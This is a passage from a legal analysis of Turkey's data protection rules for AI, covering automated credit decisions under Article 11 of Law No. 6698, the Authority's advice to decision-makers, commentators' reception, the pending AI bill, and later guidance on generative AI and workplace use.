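Neither version contains a Turkish equivalent of "human decision makers". Two sets of lawyers chose the same general word, so the change probably comes from the Authority's text, but it is unclear whether the Authority intended it. The Authority may simply have shortened the phrase because the neighbouring advice already concerns human intervention in decisions.

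A loan officer is an individual, so the Turkish wording covers an officer who wants to approve an application despite a low score. But it no longer singles out the decision-maker, who most needs the protection. An officer who overrides the score takes a personal risk if the borrower defaults, whereas nobody is likely to blame an officer who followed it. The bank would have to promise not to hold a reasoned departure from the score against the officer, and the Recommendations cannot force it to do so.

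The freedom not to rely on an AI system protects credit applicants less than the word "individuals" suggests. A customer can ignore a loan recommendation from a banking app. But with a credit score, the bank relies on the system, so the applicant's freedom not to rely on it doesn't affect the bank's decision. To stop the bank from following the score blindly, the applicant needs the right to object or a human reviewer.

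### Controls for users

The Authority also recommends several controls that people can use without waiting for an adverse decision. One is information about the reasons, methods and possible results of the processing. In the Turkish text that Badur quotes, the Authority recommends in the same sentence an effective approval mechanism "for necessary cases" (*gerekli haller için*).

An accurate explanation of methods can still be useless to the people who receive it. Badur cites a hypothetical notice from a video platform, which explains that neural networks and deep learning calculate the link between a person's interests and viewing history. The notice identifies the purpose, but its length and technical terms are likely to confuse viewers. A lender would do better to name the main kinds of data behind a score and say that a low score may lead to refusal. Such openness has constitutional support.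 In a 2022 decision that Badur quotes, the Constitutional Court connected the transparency of personal data with the constitutional right to be informed about one's data and to access it.

The approval mechanism is only "for necessary cases", so a lender that validly relies on a condition other than consent does not need approval for the same processing. Badur would go further and let people consent separately to having an AI system process their data. People would have a real choice only if they could decline and still apply, for example by having an employee assess them.

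Kaledelen and colleagues report the Authority's advice that data subjects should have a right to stop the processing. The Law gives them no general right to do so. People can withdraw consent where the processing depends on it, and under Article 15 the Board can halt processing that is clearly unlawful and threatens harm that would be difficult or impossible to repair. The Authority's advice suits a shopping app better than a bank, which is legally required to keep some records.

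The Recommendations are closer to the statute on deletion. Article 7 already requires the controller to delete, destroy or anonymise data once the reasons for processing them no longer exist, on its own initiative or at the data subject's request. According to Badur, the Authority wants AI systems designed to make this possible. That is a practical addition, since a company that never recorded where it copied a customer's data will struggle to delete them later.

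The Authority also recommends offering users alternatives that interfere less with their personality rights, which in civil law protect interests such as privacy, honour and physical integrity. For example, a phone could offer a PIN as well as face recognition. Law No. 6698 does not expressly require such a choice, but the principle of proportionality may have the same effect when the less intrusive option works equally well.

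The Recommendations also say that people should be able to object to processing based on technologies that influence their opinions and personal development. Article 11 of Law No. 6698 covers this poorly, because a video feed that steers a teenager towards ever more extreme political content may never produce an identifiable result against that teenager. Badur's discussion of children shows why it is useful to be able to object before such a result occurs. Online games can profile children to find those most likely to spend money, and a profile made in childhood can follow someone into adult life. The law has no general right to object to processing like the one in Article 21 of the GDPR, so the Recommendations go considerably further than it does.

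### Criticism of the statute

The most detailed criticism of Article 11 predates the Recommendations. In *Yapay Zeka Karşısında Kişisel Verilerin Korunması ve Revizyon İhtiyacı*, accepted in April 2021, Erdem Büyüksağiş argues that a right to object after a decision does not fit the Law's aim of protecting fundamental rights. People who do not know why an algorithm rejected them, or by what criteria, cannot object effectively, and by the time they do object, the consequences may be irreversible. Badur agrees, and both want a human to check important algorithmic decisions before they take effect.

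Büyüksağiş gives an example that involves no special categories of data. Police patrol poor districts more often and therefore record more offences there. Algorithms trained on those records recommend still more patrols. Employers begin to reject applicants from these districts, and other employers' software treats the earlier rejections as evidence that the applicants are unsuitable. Unemployment rises and may push crime up further, and an objection to one rejection would not break this cycle.

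Some of the criticism goes too far. Controllers must still satisfy Articles 4 and 5 when they process ordinary personal data solely by automated means, although Büyüksağiş writes that Turkish law leaves such processing free. The article also blames the gap partly on parliament's failure to consider the preparatory work for the GDPR, but the drafters already had a model for stronger protection in the older Directive 95/46/EC. They relied on that directive but did not copy its right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions.

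Büyüksağiş proposes adding a rule similar to Article 22 of the GDPR, with explicit consent as a condition. Algorithmic decisions made without consent would be void. People would also have the right to be told the logic of a decision and its expected consequences, to complain to the Board, and to claim compensation without proving fault. Turkish law already allows complaints to the Board and claims for damage from unlawful processing, so the main change is liability without fault. This would help applicants, who find it hard to prove that a missed opportunity caused a financial loss. Büyüksağiş suggests using Article 66(3) of the Code of Obligations until parliament acts. That article makes a business liable for damage from its activities unless it proves that its organisation was suitable for preventing the damage.

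Bilir's statement to parliament partly answers this criticism. If every objection leads to human review, Article 11 is stronger than it looks. But people would still have to object without knowing the reasons for a decision, and the review would come only after it was made. One argument for automation is that algorithms decide more objectively than people do, a claim for which Büyüksağiş cites two Swiss scholars, Thouvenin and Früh. That may be true of some systems, and a biased loan officer would not protect applicants. This is a good reason to compare human and automated decisions, but it does not justify leaving applicants without an explanation.

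Copying Article 22 of the GDPR would change less than critics may hope, because it still lets lenders automate decisions if they satisfy the contract or consent exception. Applicants would benefit mostly from the guarantees attached to those exceptions, especially access to a human who can change the outcome.

### A refused loan applicant

Suppose a hotel worker in Antalya, who earns most of her income in summer, applies to the lender from the previous section. The lender's scoring model uses data showing several months of low income, and the lender's website refuses her within seconds.

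If no human was involved, Article 11(1)(g) clearly applies, because the analysis was exclusively automated and the result went against her. She can object to the lender, which must answer within 30 days. If it refuses, gives an inadequate answer or does not reply, she can complain to the Board. Under Badur's analysis of profiling, a credit score is itself personal data, so she can also ask for information about it and have any incorrect data corrected.

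The Law does not expressly require the lender to reconsider her application or grant the loan. On Bilir's reading, a person should at least look at the application. Under the Recommendations, the lender would also have warned her that the system might refuse her and let her explain her seasonal income before the decision. In the EU, the lender would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and she could demand a human review under the contract or consent exception.

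Article 11 should still apply if an employee confirms 300 scores a day without opening a file. The lender could argue that a human made the decision, but the article's test is whether automated systems alone *analysed* the data. The employee analysed nothing, so the refusal still resulted from an exclusively automated analysis. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the test is instead whether the *decision* was based solely on automated processing. Bilir's definition leads to the same conclusion about Article 11 if "human intervention" means more than a click, but he did not discuss such a case.

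EU law is clearer on this point. In their guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection regulators said a controller cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR with token human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

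The employee is free not to rely on the score, but can hardly use that freedom while reviewing 300 files a day. An eight-hour shift without breaks leaves 96 seconds per file. To make the review genuine, the lender would have to give the employee fewer files, access to the applicant's explanation and permission to depart from the score. It should also record how often employees depart from it. The applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether anyone read her file, but the Board can demand the lender's records when it investigates her complaint.

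## Advice to decision-makers, reception and later guidance

In the third part of the Recommendations, the Authority addresses "decision-makers" (*karar alıcılar*). It defined developers, manufacturers and service providers but not this group, so lawyers have had to work out for themselves who should follow the advice. The term probably does not include people such as loan officers, even though they make decisions all day.

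### Who the decision-makers are

GKC Partners, the Turkish partner firm of White & Case, takes "decision-makers" to mean the legislature and policy makers, based on EU documents. In the firm's Turkish version, Kaledelen and colleagues write "legislative and regulatory bodies", which would include the Authority itself. CottGroup takes the term to mean managers, public authorities and senior private-sector representatives who decide to use AI in their own organisations. In *Personal Data Protection Authority Has Published A Guide On Data Security* (2021), the law firm Moroglu Arseven refers to institutions and organisations in a decision-making position, which could mean a ministry or a bank.

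The matching part of the Council of Europe Guidelines is headed "legislators and policy makers", which supports GKC's reading. Much of the advice also suits only the state. A bank, for example, can do little to make the competition and data protection regulators work together, and has little reason to pay for the public's digital literacy. CottGroup solves this by narrowing the advice, so that literacy programmes are for employees and service users, and codes of conduct are company rules that extend to business partners.

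Still, a company can adopt a risk procedure or give human reviewers a role as easily as a ministry can. CottGroup's reading also covers firms that fall outside the three defined groups. A firm that uses bought software to screen its own job applicants, for example, does not develop or produce AI or use it to offer products or services, so only the general part of the Recommendations clearly applies to it. In the Authority's presentation to parliament, according to the TBMM minutes, Turgut Bilgiç named the three defined groups as the main actors and summarised the advice to decision-makers without explaining who they were.

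"Decision-makers" most likely means public bodies that make law or policy on AI. Company managers can use the points that fit them, but the Authority probably did not write this advice for them.

### What the Authority advises

Under the Recommendations, decision-makers should observe the principle of accountability at every stage, which means following the rules and being able to show that they do. Article 4 of Law No. 6698 does not list this principle. Güçlütürk explains in *AI-Related Personal Data Processing Under the Turkish Data Protection Law* that the Authority and legal scholars often derive unlisted principles from the requirement of lawfulness and fairness.

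The Recommendations also advise decision-makers to adopt risk assessment procedures and draw up an application matrix by sector, application, hardware and software. Gürkaynak and colleagues report this advice without explaining the matrix. CottGroup interprets it as a record of the risks in each sector and application that allows comparison between different hardware and software. The risks of face recognition, for example, depend on all four. A phone that unlocks for its owner and keeps the image on the device poses little risk to anyone else. A shopping centre might use similar software to identify every visitor and send the images to a central server, which is far more intrusive. Developers could also use a published matrix to see which projects are risky enough to need a privacy impact assessment.

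The Authority also recommends codes of conduct and certification. Under the GDPR, a controller can cite an approved code or certificate as evidence that it complies. Law No. 6698 has no such scheme, so a certificate for an AI system would have no defined legal effect in Turkey.

The Authority changed several of the Council of Europe's points for policy makers, judging by the rendering by Gürkaynak and colleagues.

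| Subject | Council of Europe Guidelines | Recommendations, as rendered by Gürkaynak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Public buyers should impose duties of transparency, prior impact assessment and vigilance on AI suppliers | No corresponding point in the rendering |
| Monitoring | Supervisory authorities should have the resources to monitor suppliers' vigilance programmes | Decision-makers should provide resources to monitor whether models serve a different context or purpose |
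| Consultation | Developers, manufacturers and service providers should consult supervisory authorities about applications with a potentially significant impact on rights | The same advice, without naming who should do the consulting |
| Cooperation | Data protection authorities should work with consumer, competition, anti-discrimination, sector and media regulators | Supervisors should cooperate with other bodies on privacy, consumer protection, competition and anti-discrimination |
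| Research | Policy makers should support human rights-oriented AI research | Decision-makers should support research that measures human rights, ethical, sociological and psychological effects |
| Open software | No corresponding point | Decision-makers should encourage open software for safe, fair, lawful and ethical data sharing |

The procurement duties are also absent from the summaries by White & Case, Kaledelen and colleagues, CottGroup and Moroglu Arseven, and Turgut Bilgiç did not mention them to parliament. Summaries omit details, so only the Authority's Turkish text can confirm whether the Authority dropped the duties. They would have been valuable because a contract binds a supplier even when guidance does not. For example, a municipality buying software to detect benefit fraud could require the supplier to show error rates for different groups of claimants. If the supplier did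 not, the municipality could enforce the contract without waiting for an AI law.

The Authority advises decision-makers to pay for monitoring of changes of use because it is concerned about models taken out of context. The translation does not specify which body should carry out these checks. A regulator would also need a way to learn that, for example, a hospital's model had been sold to an employer, and Law No. 6698 does not require anyone to report such a sale.

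It is also unclear who should approach the supervisory authorities. Kaledelen and colleagues say decision-makers should, using the verb *başvurmak*, which can mean "consult" or "apply to". Turgut Bilgiç instead told parliament about ways to object and apply to these authorities, which sounds more like a complaint procedure for data subjects. If decision-makers are legislators, the advice resembles Article 36(4) of the GDPR, which requires EU governments to consult the data protection regulator when preparing legislation on data processing.

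Turkish regulators already cooperate to some extent. According to the TBMM minutes, Bilir said the Authority relies on the telecommunications regulator, the BTK, to report data leaks because it has no comparable detection system. It had also consulted the Supreme Election Council on a guide to personal data in elections. Responsibility for AI was less clear. Rıdvan Kahveci, a BTK vice-president, told the same meeting the BTK had no direct duty concerning AI, although the government's action plan for 2024 and 2025 gave it a supporting role in four actions.

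The Authority advises investment in digital literacy, so that people understand AI applications and their effects, and privacy training for developers. The BTK was already preparing material on nine kinds of literacy, including digital literacy, with the Ministry of Education, according to Mustafa Ermiş, who heads its training department. Lütfiye Selva Çam, a member of parliament, asked whether the BTK measured the effect of its courses. Ermiş replied that it collected feedback and issued certificates of attendance, but the certificates were not enough and a new assessment system was coming.

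Open software, which Kaledelen and colleagues translate more specifically as "open source", would let outsiders inspect how a system handles data, but it does not make the data lawful. TRAI, the Turkish AI initiative, gives the example of a company that uses open datasets and models but cannot confirm that their contents comply with Law No. 6698.

### Reception

Most of the early commentary only summarised the Recommendations. Of five law-firm notes from September and October 2021, the two by Gürkaynak and colleagues and by GKC contain some assessment. Moroglu Arseven's note selects nine points without evaluating them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Personal Data Protection Authority has published its Recommendations* (2021) and Mondaq's *Personal Data Protection Authority Has Published Its Recommendations* also appear only to summarise. This is normal for client bulletins, but it makes the number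 of articles a poor measure of how closely lawyers examined the text.

Gürkaynak and colleagues call the Recommendations a "roadmap" and say the Authority aimed to provide clarity. This description is fair as far as the order of work is concerned, since the Authority tells developers to assign roles and plan compliance at the start of a project. It is too generous to the advice for decision-makers, because readers cannot follow that advice confidently if they don't know whether it is meant for them.

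GKC is more reserved, calling the advice general and describing each point as a separate matter of debate. It attributes the document to the influence of the EU's work on AI. The criticism that the advice is general is sound, especially for the application matrix. The attribution to EU influence is only partly right, because the Authority's main model was the Council of Europe Guidelines, which are not an EU text.

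Later commentators have paid more attention to what should follow. CottGroup calls the April 2025 edition of the text an important and constructive starting point. The company expects the Board's decisions to shape how explainability, accountability and human intervention develop, and advises organisations to prepare by following GDPR standards as well as Turkish law. CottGroup sells AI and data governance services, so it has a commercial interest in advising clients to do more than the Law requires. The advice is still sensible for companies with EU customers, since they may have to comply with the GDPR anyway.

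TRAI's 2024 report focuses more on practical cases than on evaluating the Authority's text. It links biased credit-scoring and recruitment models to fairness, transparency and privacy. It recommends that companies' internal and independent audits check whether AI systems comply with ethical principles and the law, and that people from law, economics, computer science and sociology take part in oversight. These recommendations are more concrete than the Authority's advice on accountability, but following them would be expensive for a small firm.

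Güçlütürk, a law scholar at Galatasaray University, calls the Recommendations "particularly significant" for the question of when AI may lawfully process personal data, but much of the article's analysis rests on the statute and on Board decisions. In one decision from 2020, the Board found that a transport app had broken the Law by using customer data to score customers without mentioning it in the privacy notice or terms of service. In another, the Board found that an online shop had committed a violation by processing users' credit history and financial information, even if the users had given explicit consent, because they could not have foreseen it. Both decisions predate the Recommendations, so the Board could already act against objectionable scoring without AI-specific guidance.

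Güçlütürk also argues that data protection principles are flexible enough to allow AI development. The article comes from a series that Meta and the university organised together, and Meta has an interest in that conclusion. But Güçlütürk rejects a reading of Turkish law that would help AI companies. The GDPR allows a controller to reuse data for a compatible purpose, whereas Güçlütürk concludes that Turkish law requires the controller to satisfy all the conditions again.

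### The claim to be first

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy was published before the Recommendations, so Bilir's claim that the Recommendations were the first document on AI published in Turkey is wrong if he meant documents of every kind. Moroglu Arseven presented the two documents in that order in October 2021. Earlier in the meeting where Bilir made this claim, Mahmut Esat Yıldırım of the BTK had quoted the Strategy's definition of AI as the ability of a computer, or a robot controlled by one, to perform activities in a similar way to intelligent beings.

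Bilir qualified the claim as reflecting the Authority's findings so far. The Recommendations may have been the first official Turkish guidance specifically on personal data in AI, which is a narrower and more plausible claim. GKC claimed that they were the Authority's first publication on AI applications, which does not conflict with the Strategy.

### The call for an AI law

A bill already existed when Bilir told parliament in February 2025 that Turkey needs a separate AI law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Artificial Intelligence Law, number 2/2234, dates from 24 June 2024. It would apply to providers, users, importers, suppliers and distributors of AI systems, and to people affected by them. The bill would require risk assessments during development and use, and high-risk systems would need registration and a conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the legal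 requirements).

The bill would make risk assessment, which the Authority only recommends, a legal duty. It also has a more complete list of parties. A company that screens job applicants with bought software would be a user, so including it would not require a broad reading of "decision-maker".

A data protection statute cannot do all of this. TRAI mentions a factory robot that injures a worker because of a fault in its model. If the robot processes no personal data, Law No. 6698 does not apply. Yıldırım also told the commission that questions of legal responsibility, and of who owns data and ideas produced with AI, were unsettled.

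Gün + Partners describe the Recommendations as principles to follow until parliament passes specific legislation. The firm wants a law based on levels of risk, like the EU's AI Act, and binding rules based on Article 22 of the GDPR. The two proposals complement each other because the AI Act mainly regulates systems and the companies that supply or use them, while Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision. In April 2026, Morrison Foerster still listed the bill as a draft, nearly two years after its introduction.

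### Guidance on generative AI

In the meantime the Authority has continued to publish guidance, including a 2024 information note on chatbots that uses ChatGPT as the example. The Recommendations contain much more advice for people who build AI than for people who use it. EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025) reports a later announcement, dated 24 February 2025, for users of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The Authority advised them not to enter names, addresses, telephone numbers or identity details, and to phrase their questions in anonymous and general terms.

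On 24 November 2025 the Authority published a longer guide to generative AI and personal data. Gen Temizer's *Turkish DPA Publishes Guideline on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection* describes a guide of 15 questions that focuses on the principles and duties in Law No. 6698. Mondaq notes that the Authority explained several terms it had not previously defined, including deep learning, artificial neural networks and deepfakes.

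Yazıcıoğlu, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, list the guide's main recommendations:

- privacy by design and by default;
- impact assessments;
- privacy-enhancing technologies;
- diverse red teaming;
- priority for trusted data sources;
- regular validation checks.

In 2021 the Authority had already recommended impact assessments and data protection from the design stage. Red teaming is a more specific measure in which testers try to make a system fail, for instance by asking a chatbot in many ways for a private person's address. A diverse team is more likely to think of requests that the developers missed. Such tests matter more for generative AI than for a credit model that returns a score, because a chatbot can repeat personal data from its training or invent false statements about someone. Validation checks give developers a more regular way to follow the 2021 advice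 to monitor a model's accuracy.

The guide does not appear to replace the Recommendations, since Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues present the two documents side by side. It is no more binding than the Recommendations.

### Generative AI at work

In February 2026 the Authority published *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı* (2026), a document for employers on the use of generative AI tools in workplaces. It deals mainly with "shadow AI", the use of such tools by employees without their employer's knowledge or approval. The Authority says this is already a real risk for many organisations. It mentions meeting notes, internal correspondence, draft reports and information about employees or customers. Employers may not know which tools their staff use, what data they enter or what they do with the results.

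TRAI had given almost the same example in 2024, describing employees who enter data into large language models in breach of Law No. 6698 and without their organisation's oversight. The Recommendations are hard to apply here because an employee who pastes a complaint into a public chatbot has not started an AI project, so there is no design stage at which to assign roles or assess risks. The 2026 document therefore reaches many of the managers whom CottGroup wanted to count as decision-makers, without relying on that term.

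The legal consequences can be serious even though the document is meant to raise awareness. Suppose a hotel employee pastes a complaint containing a guest's name and health details into a chatbot run from another country. The hotel is normally the controller, and the employee may have sent special category data abroad. Bilir described the Law's approach to foreign transfers as restrictive. A company can use a standard contract without the Authority's permission but must notify the Authority. By February 2025, the Authority had received 1,570 such notifications. A hotel that does not know about the chatbot is unlikely to have signed such a contract with the chatbot's provider.

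A total ban on these tools would be hard to enforce, since employees can use their own phones. An approved tool with clear limits on what staff may enter would probably protect guests better.

### Alignment with the GDPR

The government has repeatedly postponed aligning Law No. 6698 with the GDPR. Güçlütürk cites a presidential programme of 30 October 2024 that set a target of the end of 2025. The later target of the third quarter of 2026 has also passed, which leaves the end-of-year date that Erdem & Erdem report. Given these delays, companies should not plan around any particular date.

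Fully aligning Turkish law with the GDPR would give a legal basis to several of the Authority's suggestions to decision-makers. It would add rules on codes of conduct and certification, and could require the government to consult the Authority on draft legislation. It would not be a substitute for an AI law, because the GDPR applies only to personal data.

### Use in the Board's decisions

None of the commentators discussed here identifies a Board decision that cites the Recommendations. This is weak evidence that none exists, because, as Güçlütürk points out, the Authority publishes only summaries of selected decisions. A summary could also omit a citation that appears in the full text.

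The Board can nevertheless make practical advice nearly binding. In its 2025 survey, EY describes a consent decision in which the Board told controllers to offer separate, optional choices and not to present permission for marketing messages as a condition of service. The Board also told them to train their staff regularly and warned that it would impose sanctions under Article 18 if they did not comply. It could do the same for AI, for example by requiring lenders to document why a scoring model needs each type of data.
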